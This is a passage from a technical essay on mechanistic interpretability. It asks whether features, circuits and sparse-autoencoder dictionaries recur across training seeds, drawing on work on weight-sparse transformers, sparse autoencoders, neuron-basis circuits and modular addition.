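A value near 1 would mean that features return to their old units about as well as any matching could achieve, and a value near 0 would mean that the mask has no effect on where they go. Suppose the totals for a layer of 64 units were 8 for same-numbered units, 2 for random pairs and 26 for the best matching. Then I would be (8 − 2)/(26 − 2), or 0.25. The matching and the totals should come from different sets of images, because an algorithm that searches for high correlations will also find accidental ones. Units that pruning has almost disconnected are best left out, since two inactive units agree even if neither has learned a feature.

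A second test would keep the starting weights and change the mask. Each network trained from B's checkpoint under A's unaltered mask can be compared with the original dense run of B. If same-numbered units in the two networks still respond alike, the starting weights have kept features in place despite an unsuitable mask. The size of this effect, compared with I, would show whether the mask or the starting weights have more influence on individual units, and not only on predictions.

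InceptionV1 would suit either experiment because its curve detectors are so well documented. Nick Cammarata has recently retrained it many times, but the experiments in the summary of Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* vary its architecture and size, not the sparsity of its weights. With an improved architecture and the same training data, 99% to 100% of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range in size, and found that a single neuron covered many kinds of car in small versions, while separate neurons covered specific kinds in large ones.

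This matters for pruning if having few weights affects a network the same way as having few units. A pruned network might then relearn one broad car detector where its dense original had several narrow ones. It would still detect cars, but none of the narrow detectors would return, and a one-to-one matching would count most of them as lost.

### Transformers that train with few weights

Lottery tickets use a mask derived from a trained dense network. In the weight-sparse transformers that Gao and colleagues built at OpenAI, the connections develop during training, so they can also differ from seed to seed.

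Most of their models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, and all learn to predict Python code. Each training step updates every weight, including those that are currently zero, then sets all but the largest to zero again. A removed connection can therefore return, but only if a single update makes its weight larger than one of the weights that were kept. Every neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, so that fewer neurons become permanently inactive. Activations are limited less strictly, with about one in four allowed to be nonzero at each point in the model.

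The network doesn't reach its target sparsity until halfway through training, or later for the largest and sparsest models. Units can therefore begin to specialise while the network is still fairly dense, and the connections they rely on are more likely to survive. The mask and the weights also come from the same run, so they can't fail to fit each other as they can in a lottery ticket experiment, where they may come from different runs.

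Nothing in these rules ties a feature to the same unit number from run to run, but sparse weights remove another obstacle to comparing runs. Separate runs of a dense transformer seem to differ by something close to a rotation of the residual stream. Rotating two channels by 45 degrees turns a pair of weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71), which doubles the number of nonzero weights. A general rotation would fill in nearly all the zeros and exceed the limit on nonzero weights. Reordering the channels, or flipping the sign of one throughout the network, leaves the count unchanged. If two sparse runs learn equivalent solutions, researchers should therefore be able to line them up channel by channel, which is much harder in dense models.

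### Finding a minimal circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations of a piece of code. To choose which nodes to freeze at their average activation, they adjust an on-off switch on each one to minimise

task loss + λ × (number of nodes switched on)

where λ sets the price of a node. A switch has no useful gradient, because a small change in its setting usually has no effect at all. For the training step they therefore pretend that it is a smooth curve. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

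Circuit size here means the number of edges. At any given task loss, circuits from a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those from a dense model that predicted ordinary code equally well. Freezing only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance. The circuits are therefore necessary for the tasks, as well as sufficient after pruning.

One of them determines whether a list of numbers should close with one bracket or two. It has three steps:

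1. The embedding of an opening bracket, the vector that represents the token as it enters the model, writes to three channels of the residual stream.
2. An attention head in layer 2 reads those channels and averages the result over all the tokens so far. It writes this average to channel 1249, which then serves as a measure of how deeply the list is nested.
3. A head in layer 4 compares the value on channel 1249 with a threshold. Above the threshold, it raises the probability of a double bracket.

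Because the circuit takes an average instead of a count, its behaviour depends on the length of the text. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one among 10 has an average of 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the circuit treats it as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it. Unmatched brackets in a comment before a flat list also made the model close two brackets.

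A new seed would probably change the channel number, 1249, but it might not change the averaging. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists. This suggests they average too, although other methods of tracking depth could also fail over long distances. Such errors are useful evidence because they let researchers compare algorithms without matching units.

The redundant nodes that Gao and colleagues removed by hand include a near copy of part of this circuit. A head in layer 3 does essentially the same thing as the one in layer 2, and layer 3 also writes to channel 1249. When they replaced what layer 3 writes to that channel with a multiple of what layer 2 writes, plus a constant, the loss on ordinary code rose by 0.0007, compared with 0.004 when they removed layer 3's write. If a second run had learned only one copy, the two runs would have different lists of nodes but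 the same simplified description.

### Do two seeds give the same circuit?

Comparisons of circuits between weight-sparse transformers that differ only in their seed are hard to find. Gao and colleagues compare dense and sparse models token by token and find that they predict largely the same tokens poorly, with about as much agreement as two dense models trained from different seeds. But this comparison covers only how well the models predict, and some tokens are harder to predict for any competent model.

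Gao and colleagues also trained a four-layer sparse model whose circuit for closing quotation marks resembles the one they had found in a deeper model. Both circuits have a channel that distinguishes single from double marks. This is an encouraging sign that the algorithm recurs, but they describe the resemblance only as qualitative. The four-layer model was also not a simple repeat of the first, because it was trained alongside a dense model, with linear maps between the two and an extra objective that made their computations correspond.

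Sheng and Fu trained three seeds at each of five sparsity levels, so suitable models exist. Their comparison of a dense model with a 75% sparse one showed how much the result can depend on the extraction method.

The method can even produce different circuits from a single network. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reimplemented the approach on a model trained on simple children's stories. In most cases, sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense one. Drori then ran the pruning search 100 times on one trained model, with different random seeds. The task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged ...", in which the missing pronoun refers to the first name. The two names in the search examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by reading the first name, or by reading the second and choosing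 the pronoun of the opposite gender.

Of the 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss. When Drori tested those circuits on sentences with two names of the same gender, many gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, as the second strategy would. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on that strategy. All the searches used the same model, but if the circuits had come from 77 separately trained models, one could easily have concluded that training had produced two different algorithms.

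Pruning can also change what a node does. One node responded positively to male names in the full model but negatively to female names in the pruned one. Drori even found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". It used about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the ordinary version of the task. Drori's searches set unwanted nodes to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than freezing those nodes at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful. Drori treats the results as evidence against this pruning method, not against sparse training itself.

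Another approach avoids choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places. To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the program applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back (the recovery). They repeated this with the weight active only where the program did not apply (the inverse). The description's score is

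min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A description that is too narrow has low recovery, and one that misses places where the weight matters has a high inverse. They also rejected any description that applied to more than half of the text. On new text, about 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' model reliably scored at least 0.75, compared with 9.6% for Drori's sparse model, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70m.

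Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used these descriptions to study single models, but the descriptions could also help compare models trained from different seeds. A program written for a weight in one model can be tested on every weight in another, without matching any units beforehand. If it scores highly on one, the two weights matter in the same situations. The method would leave out most weights, since even in the best model about 85% have no reliable description.

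### What a proper comparison would need

The basic experiment is to train several weight-sparse transformers with the same architecture, data and sparsity but different random seeds. It also needs dense models with the same loss on ordinary text, because otherwise a difference in ability could look like an effect of sparsity. For each task, the pruning search should run many times on every model. Circuits from different models count as different only if they differ more than circuits from repeated searches on one model do.

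Matching should use ordinary code rather than the task examples, because two neurons that distinguish single from double quotation marks will look alike on a task about quotation marks even if they do unrelated things elsewhere. The residual channels need a single matching for all layers that allows for flipped signs. As in the studies of dense models, a comparison with rotated activations would show whether the individual channels recur or only the space they span.

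Comparing edges would then be an unusually strong test. In a dense network every possible connection exists, so a connection between two matched units is not evidence that the same circuit was relearned. In Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Leo Gao, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes this as the method's big advantage because it is a straightforward way to be sure that interactions are sparse. The circuit for closing quotation marks has nine edges. If matched nodes in a second model were connected no more often than other nodes, an average of 0.009 of those edges would recur, and the probability of two or more recurring would be under one in 20,000. Some nodes have many more connections than others, so the actual baseline should use pairs of nodes with as many connections as the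 matched ones.

If the edges don't recur, the models may still use the same algorithm. The bracket task provides a simple way to check, because every model that averages should fail as lists get longer or as stray brackets appear before them. If the models all failed in these ways but had different edges, that would suggest they use one algorithm that can be wired in several ways.

None of this would show whether sparse wiring returns a feature to the same unit, because each seed produces its own wiring. To test that, one would take the finished mask from a single run, draw new random weights and train again under it. In Gao and colleagues' model, channel 985 of the first MLP layer detects quotation marks and channel 460 distinguishes single from double ones, so one would check whether the same channels do this after retraining. A control group would train under random masks that give every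 unit the same number of connections as before, to separate the effect of the learned wiring from that of sparsity alone. The retrained models might well perform worse than the original because they would start sparse, and Gao and colleagues found that starting dense and removing weights gradually helps training a great deal. A missing quotation-mark detector could then simply reflect poor training, so the comparison should be limited to models that can still close a string correctly.

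## Retraining sparse autoencoders on one fixed network

If two separately trained networks seem to have different features, either the networks differ or the method of finding features gave inconsistent results. Researchers can isolate the second cause by training a sparse autoencoder twice on the same network.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one MLP layer of Meta's language model Llama 3 8B. When they changed only the random starting weights, just 30% of the features reappeared.

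### Why many dictionaries fit one network

For one activation vector x, the standard autoencoder loss is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x), where x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here λ sets how strongly activations are penalized. The directions dᵢ have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations for each input.

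Renumbering the features leaves either version unchanged, just as it does for the hidden units of any network. But two dictionaries can also fit equally well without being reordered copies of each other. Suppose the activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. Three directions 120° apart can reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two of them active at a time and an average total activation of about 1.65. If we turn all three directions by 60°, the reconstruction stays exact and the average total stays the same, but each new direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the nearest old one.

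Now suppose the activations lie only at 0°, 120° and 240°. The original three directions need a total activation of 1 for each point, while the turned ones need 2, so the original dictionary has the lower loss. Whether the loss favours one dictionary therefore depends on whether the activations have a sparse structure.

Limited dictionary size can also make runs differ. If a network has 100,000 features and the dictionary has room for 4,096, two runs can fill the last entries with different rare features at almost the same loss. Even when one dictionary is best, training may not reach it because the loss is nonconvex, meaning it has many separate low points. Paulo and Belrose attribute the variation between seeds to this nonconvexity.

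### How many features come back

Each autoencoder feature has two directions. The encoder direction determines when the feature is active, and the decoder direction dᵢ is what it adds to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match features twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a feature as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

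By this rule, two autoencoders trained on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. Allowing several features to have the same partner hardly changed the result. The similarities also fell into a high group and a low group, so the count doesn't depend entirely on the exact threshold.

Training with more seeds recovers some of the missing features, but slowly. About 58% of the features appeared in only one autoencoder when there were two, and about 35% still did when there were nine. A curve that levels off above zero fitted this decline much better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would be unique to one run however many runs there were, though this extrapolates far beyond nine runs.

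Paulo and Belrose also checked whether the unshared features were noise. A language model described each feature from examples, and they scored how well the description predicted which passages would activate it. Features shared by more seeds scored higher on average, but many unshared ones also scored well. One of these was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the second dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a quite different description. A researcher with only the second dictionary might never have noticed the citation feature.

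Wider dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with the activity penalty were more consistent than TopK ones, even at the same sparsity. The 30% overlap for Llama therefore applies to one design at one size, and could be higher for the same model with a smaller dictionary or a different loss.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high. Researchers at Google DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, started from the same random seed. An earlier study had matched Gemma Scope features between neighbouring layers with good results, which Paulo and Belrose suspect were partly due to the shared starting weights.

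### A stable core that grows more slowly than the dictionary

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* explains how dictionaries could vary this much even if the network has one true list of features. The theory assumes that every activation vector is an exact sum of at most K "atomic" features from a much longer list. If the inputs combine these features in enough different ways, the list is essentially unique. No other dictionary can reproduce all the activations with fewer active features per input, and any smaller dictionary needs at least twice as many for some inputs.

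Real autoencoders are probably much smaller than the full list, so the paper also proves what a good undersized dictionary must contain. A dictionary of size m recovers atomic feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features rarer than the m most common, and C is a constant. For example, suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i². Then T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers a number of features proportional to √m. Making the dictionary 64 times larger makes the guaranteed core 8 times larger, so the core's share of the dictionary falls to an eighth of what it was.

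The paper's seed test used Gemini Embedding 2, a Google model that turns a text into a vector of 3,072 numbers. It compared one extra seed with the original at each of three sizes:

| Features in dictionary | Active per input | Matched under new seed | Persistent, original seed | Persistent, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 (91.8%) | 303 (59.2%) | 293 (57.2%) |
| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 (87.0%) | 2,974 (72.6%) | 2,979 (72.7%) |
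| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 (54.5%) | 15,881 (48.5%) | 15,998 (48.8%) |

The share of matched features falls as dictionaries get larger, but their number rises 38-fold from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Paulo and Belrose concluded from the falling share that autoencoders seem to diverge as they grow. You would expect the same pattern if larger dictionaries recovered more real features, but the number of unstable ones grew even faster.

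Size may not explain all of the drop, because the largest dictionary also had twice as many active features per input, and Paulo and Belrose found that having more active features lowers agreement. The 54.5% is not directly comparable with their 42% for a dictionary of the same size, because the models differ and the atomic-features paper matched only decoder directions.

The last two columns come from a test of whether features reappear in larger dictionaries. A feature is persistent if it has a one-to-one match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary up to 131,072 features. A feature from the 512-feature dictionary has to pass eight comparisons and one from the 32,768-feature dictionary only two, so percentages in different rows aren't directly comparable. The test compares the original feature with each larger dictionary separately, so the feature's matches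 need not resemble each other. Two directions that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular.

A feature that reappears under a new seed may not persist in larger dictionaries. At the smallest size, 470 features matched under a new seed but only 303 persisted in all the larger dictionaries, so at least 167 matched without persisting. Two small autoencoders may both learn the same broad mixture of features because neither is large enough to represent them separately.

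Common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In the three largest dictionaries tested, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80% to 92% of the time. Dictionaries of 16,384 features trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. For principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, the shared percentage was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

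These results count against the view that an autoencoder's choice of features is arbitrary, but they don't establish that the persistent features are the ones the network uses. Texts about jazz or cheese recur in any large collection, so a method that groups texts by topic could find the same topics at every size, whatever the embedding model does with them internally.

### Autoencoders trained on the network's output

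A standard autoencoder learns to copy activations, including any part that later layers ignore. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead trained the autoencoder to preserve the network's output probabilities when its reconstruction replaced the original activations. In the middle of GPT-2 small, this end-to-end version averaged 27.5 active features per token, compared with 69.4 for a standard autoencoder that degraded the model's predictions about as much.

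Two end-to-end autoencoders trained from different seeds learned quite different features, while two standard autoencoders learned similar ones. The output alone probably constrains the features too little to make them match across seeds. For example, if the later layers use only the sum x₁ + x₂, an autoencoder can replace the activation (1, 1) with either (2, 0) or (0, 2) without changing the output, even though these two replacements are perpendicular.

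Braun and colleagues also trained a version with an extra penalty for changing the activations in later layers. Its features were again similar across seeds, and it needed only 36.8 active features per token. Seed dependence therefore comes from leaving the later activations unconstrained, not from focusing on what affects the output.

Autoencoders trained on small physics networks are a more extreme case. In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) studied networks trained to satisfy differential equations, such as those for heat flow or moving waves. They trained three autoencoders with 512 features on the 128 units of each network's last hidden layer. After optimal matching, the average cosine similarity between seeds was only 0.33 to 0.37, and 1% to 2% of features had a similarity above 0.7. For comparison, 512 random directions in 128 dimensions would have an average best match of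 about 0.27.

These dictionaries are not very sparse, which may explain the result. On average, 77 to 141 features were active at once. If K is the number of active features, the uniqueness theorem in the atomic-features paper requires any 2K directions to be linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. That is impossible here, because even the lowest average of 77 gives 154 directions, and the space has only 128 dimensions.

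Patil and colleagues argue that the features' effects are stable even though the features are not. They removed individual features from the hidden layer and measured the smallest part of the equation's space-time domain that contained 80% of the change in the output. For the heat equation, this averaged 17% of the domain, compared with 70% when they removed principal components. They describe this localisation as stable across seeds.

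The evidence for that is weak. The seeds in question belong to the physics networks, not the autoencoders, so the comparison doesn't test whether a retrained autoencoder would find equally localised features. The text gives a standard deviation below 0.05 for four of the six equations, while the table it refers to lists spreads from 0.11 to 0.33. The measure also adds less than it seems to. Because the output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, removing feature k changes the output at each point by

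fₖ(x) · W_out dₖ

where W_out is the matrix of output weights. The second factor is the same everywhere, so the effect is localised exactly when the feature's activity is. A stable result would show that sparse features are active in compact regions, which the sparsity penalty encourages anyway.

### When unmatched features belong to the same family

Some unmatched features may divide the same information differently. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2 small. The smallest had a feature for weekdays in general, while one with 49,152 features had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and so on. Researchers call this feature splitting. The general feature's direction was close to the average of the directions for the individual days.

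The same thing could happen between two seeds at one size, if one dictionary has a general weekday feature and the other has seven separate ones. If every pair of day directions has a cosine similarity of c, each direction has a similarity of √((1 + 6c)/7) with their average. For c = 0.3 this is 0.63, below the usual threshold. A one-to-one comparison would report eight unmatched features, although both dictionaries cover weekdays.

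The sparsity penalty itself encourages features to split. Suppose "pet" and "dog" are perpendicular directions, and a text about a dog contains each with a strength of 1. Two separate features have a total activation of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41, so it incurs a smaller penalty. This combined feature has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the pure dog direction. If the cutoff for a match is near that value, a small amount of noise could decide whether they count as the same feature.

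The atomic-features paper predicts that a broad feature lost in this way should come back once the dictionary is large enough to hold both it and the narrow ones. For example, in the 512-feature dictionary, one feature was active on at least 88% of the words beginning with each of "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048 features, the best detector for "a" detected every "ah" word but only 24% of "ab" words and 34% of "ap" words, which now had their own features. At 131,072 features, a general detector for "a" words had returned, and it detected at least 93% of each group.

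This dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features per input as the largest ones, so an overly tight sparsity limit may have caused most of the splitting. Two researchers using different limits could disagree about whether the network has an "a" feature, even though the network does represent the letter.

Some unmatched features are not fragments of familiar ones. Bussmann and Leask added each feature from a dictionary of 1,536 to a dictionary of 768, one at a time. Of the 657 features with no close counterpart in the smaller dictionary, 628 reduced its reconstruction error. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterpart had a similarity of only 0.35. Of the 879 features that did have a close counterpart, 598 increased the error, because the smaller dictionary already contained most of their information and adding them counted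 it twice.

This test would also work for two dictionaries of the same size trained from different seeds. If adding an unmatched feature from the second dictionary reduces the first one's error, the first was missing information that the feature carries. If it increases the error, the first probably already had that information in other features. The result won't always be clear, since 281 of the features with close counterparts also reduced the error.

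Another approach compares the spaces that groups of features span. If the columns of U and V are perpendicular unit vectors that span two r-dimensional spaces, their overlap is

‖UᵀV‖² / r

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. The overlap is 1 when the spaces are the same. The two sets of three directions in the circle example have no match above 0.5, yet they span the same plane and have an overlap of 1. Gerasimov and colleagues' title, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, describes this kind of case.

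Such a comparison needs a baseline, because two random r-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an average overlap of r/d. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, the average is 0.3% for planes but 50% for 384-dimensional subspaces. The groups also have to be chosen within each dictionary before the comparison, because searching for groups that match will find overlap by chance. Even a perfect overlap doesn't show which directions within the subspace matter.

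A reader of Bussmann and Leask's post suggested checking how often the fragments of a split feature are active together, which could help decide whether to describe them as a shared space or as separate features. Fragments that are usually active together act as coordinates for a shared space, so it is better to match the space. If they rarely appear together, they are separate alternatives within a broader feature, and it makes more sense to match the whole family with its parent.

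### Interpretable features in untrained networks

An unmatched feature may be easy to describe even if the network didn't learn it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described the features and then tried to identify which highlighted words activated them. In many settings, including the largest model, it scored about as well on the random copies as on the trained model.

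The text itself can explain much of this. A random network still maps a word to a similar vector each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. When Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise at each occurrence, the scores fell almost to chance.

The features themselves did differ. In the trained models, features in later layers tended to respond to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract properties, whereas in the random copies they responded to only one or a few words at every depth. The gap in the scores was wider for small models. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

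Heap and colleagues' result makes an interpretable unmatched feature weaker evidence of a missed part of the network's mechanism. The Supreme Court feature may reflect the similarity of court citations to one another. Testing whether the model uses the feature would require changing it and checking whether the predictions about court citations change. The persistence test would be more informative if it were also run on random networks. If features in those networks persisted at similar rates, persistence would mostly reflect the text.

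### Should two dictionaries have to agree?

Requiring agreement between seeds is most justified when researchers want a complete list of what a network represents. Some have hoped to use such a list to verify that a model will never lie. If a second seed gives a dictionary that is 70% different, a search of the first dictionary for features related to lying could miss the relevant one. Low agreement can also be a sign of too little training or the wrong sparsity. It may be possible to train for agreement. According to Paulo and Belrose, a 2024 study improved TopK autoencoders by training two seeds together and pushing them to align.

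Paulo and Belrose instead regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations. They look for useful ways to divide the activations into categories, which can be divided again. On this view, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong. A dictionary is successful if it helps to predict or change the model's behaviour, even if another seed would have produced a different one.

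Agreement across seeds is also too easy to achieve to be enough on its own. Principal component analysis uses no random seed, so it always gives the same result on the same data, but Patil and colleagues' components affected the output over much wider regions than their autoencoder features did. A dictionary of 512 features agrees well across seeds partly because it leaves out most of the features that larger dictionaries contain. Keeping only shared features would also discard rare ones that were found in a single run.

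One autoencoder's dictionary can be enough to support the claim that a network has a certain feature, provided that changing the feature has the predicted effect. Claiming that a network lacks a feature requires far more evidence, because an autoencoder trained with a different seed may find it. Before claiming that retraining the network removed a feature, a researcher should therefore train several autoencoders on each network and check that the feature reliably appears for the old network and reliably fails to appear for the new one.

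### Neurons need no second training

This problem doesn't arise with a network's neurons, which are fixed once the network is trained, so everyone who studies that network works with the same neurons. Many researchers still turned to autoencoders because they expected circuits made of neurons to be too large and the neurons too hard to interpret.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested the first expectation on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the highest-ranked ones and fixed the rest at their average activation. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

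[m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(full model) − m(∅)]

where m is the model's preference for the correct verb form and ∅ means that every neuron is fixed at its average. If the preference is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything fixed and 4.6 with the circuit active, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. They also fixed the circuit's own neurons and left the others active. If the circuit is complete, this should remove the preference.

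Earlier comparisons measured the output of each MLP layer, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this step, where a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They closed most of the remaining gap between neurons and autoencoder features by ranking the neurons with their method, RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result on the current input. A single backward pass then gives a less noisy estimate of each neuron's effect. With this ranking, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests.

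In a second task, the model had to go from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. Small groups of neurons carried the intermediate steps, such as city to state, and changing their activations changed the answer. Circuits made of neurons also have no reconstruction error, while an autoencoder's features always leave part of a layer's activations unexplained.

A small circuit can still consist of neurons that do unrelated things on other tasks. Nick Cammarata's October 2026 audit of Qwen3-32B addresses this second worry. It found that roughly 90% of neuron poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's quotation of the essay. Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's meaning branches out during training. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself",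 which doesn't contain "iy". Another seemed to respond to "pr", encoded web addresses and Bengali text, but Cammarata decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words in both.

Neel Nanda's objection that this standard is too loose applies to the "iy" neuron, which could be described as having one branching meaning or three meanings with a shared history. IBTimes UK reports that Nanda found the work interesting, but that several of the essay's examples still looked polysemantic to him and he did not think it changed the overall picture much. Hindustan Times reports a second concern, that understanding part of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete account. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when it is active alongside a neuron for socks.

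People who look hard enough for a common theme may find one in an arbitrary collection of examples. To measure the looseness, the same auditors could judge random mixtures of neurons, or neurons from an untrained network, without knowing which were which. If 90% of those also seemed to have one main job, the audit would provide little evidence about the trained network. A much lower figure would support Cammarata's view, whatever the exact definition of a job.

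Even if Cammarata is right, a basis that is fixed within one network may not be stable across training runs. Using neurons removes variation due to the autoencoder's seed, but not variation due to the network's seed. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1% to 5% of a language model's neurons had close counterparts, by their test, in the same model trained from other seeds. A circuit of 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement might correspond to 200 similar neurons in a second run, or to 300 that divide the computation differently. The neurons that matter for a task may recur more often than neurons in general, so tracing this task in Gurnee and colleagues' five runs of GPT-2 would help distinguish these possibilities.

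## Small tasks where the learned algorithm is known

Small mathematical tasks are easier to study than language models, because researchers can write the learned algorithm as a formula and see which parts of it change from seed to seed. When two runs of a language model seem to have different circuits, researchers have no correct answer to check either circuit against.

### Adding numbers with waves

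In modular addition, a network learns to give the remainder when a + b is divided by a fixed number p. With p = 12 this is clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 gives 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs, and after about 10,000 epochs it also began to answer the others correctly.

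The network had learned to treat numbers as positions on a circle. It does the following for each of a few frequencies k:

1. The embedding turns a into cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the cosine and sine of 2πk(a+b)/p, using identities such as cos(x+y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The output weights combine the result with a wave for each candidate answer c.

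The score for c is then

score(c) = Σₖ αₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

where αₖ is the positive weight on frequency k. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns, so k(a+b−c) must be a multiple of p. If p is prime and k is not a multiple of p, this happens only when c is the right answer. Any nonzero frequency therefore solves the task by itself. With p = 12 and k = 4, by contrast, answers that are off by 3, 6 or 9 would tie with the right one.

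The network in Nanda and colleagues' main run used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A weighted sum of waves at these frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. The best wrong candidate would score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. If the five frequencies have equal weight, the right answer scores 5, and the best wrong candidates, 16 away from it, score about 2.6.

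### Turning one frequency into another

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks on the same task from four seeds and found these frequencies:

| Seed | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. But the task has a symmetry that makes any single frequency equivalent to any other. If we multiply every number by a constant s, correct sums stay correct, because sa + sb = s(a + b). Suppose we give a network with frequency 16 the number 36a in place of a. Its wave becomes cos(2π · 16 · 36a/113), which is a wave of frequency 11, since 16 × 36 = 576 leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 113. If we also multiply b and the answers by 36, the network still adds correctly.

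The symmetry doesn't make all sets of frequencies equivalent. Multiplying the first seed's frequencies by 36 gives 11, 50 and 18 (frequencies k and 113 − k count as the same). Two of these match the fourth seed's frequencies, but 50 does not match 12, and no other multiplier matches all three. The 27,720 possible sets of three frequencies fall into 495 groups, and multiplication cannot turn a set in one group into a set in another. The fourth seed's set also gives a narrower margin. With equal weights, the best wrong candidate scores 2.57 out of 3 for the fourth seed and 2.36 for the first.

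Matching units one to one would miss the symmetry, because the symmetry relabels the numbers and doesn't change the order of the units. Waves of different frequencies have zero correlation over all possible inputs, so a matching algorithm would find almost nothing in common between the first and fourth seeds, even though their units do the same kind of work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by relabelling the inputs separately for each neuron so that that neuron's frequency becomes 1. Neurons from different architectures then look alike.

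### How a unit gets its frequency

A neuron's starting weights largely determine its frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks with 512 hidden neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. For a simplified version of the network, they proved that the frequency with the largest initial size and best-aligned phases (the positions of its peaks) grows fastest during training and comes to dominate the neuron.

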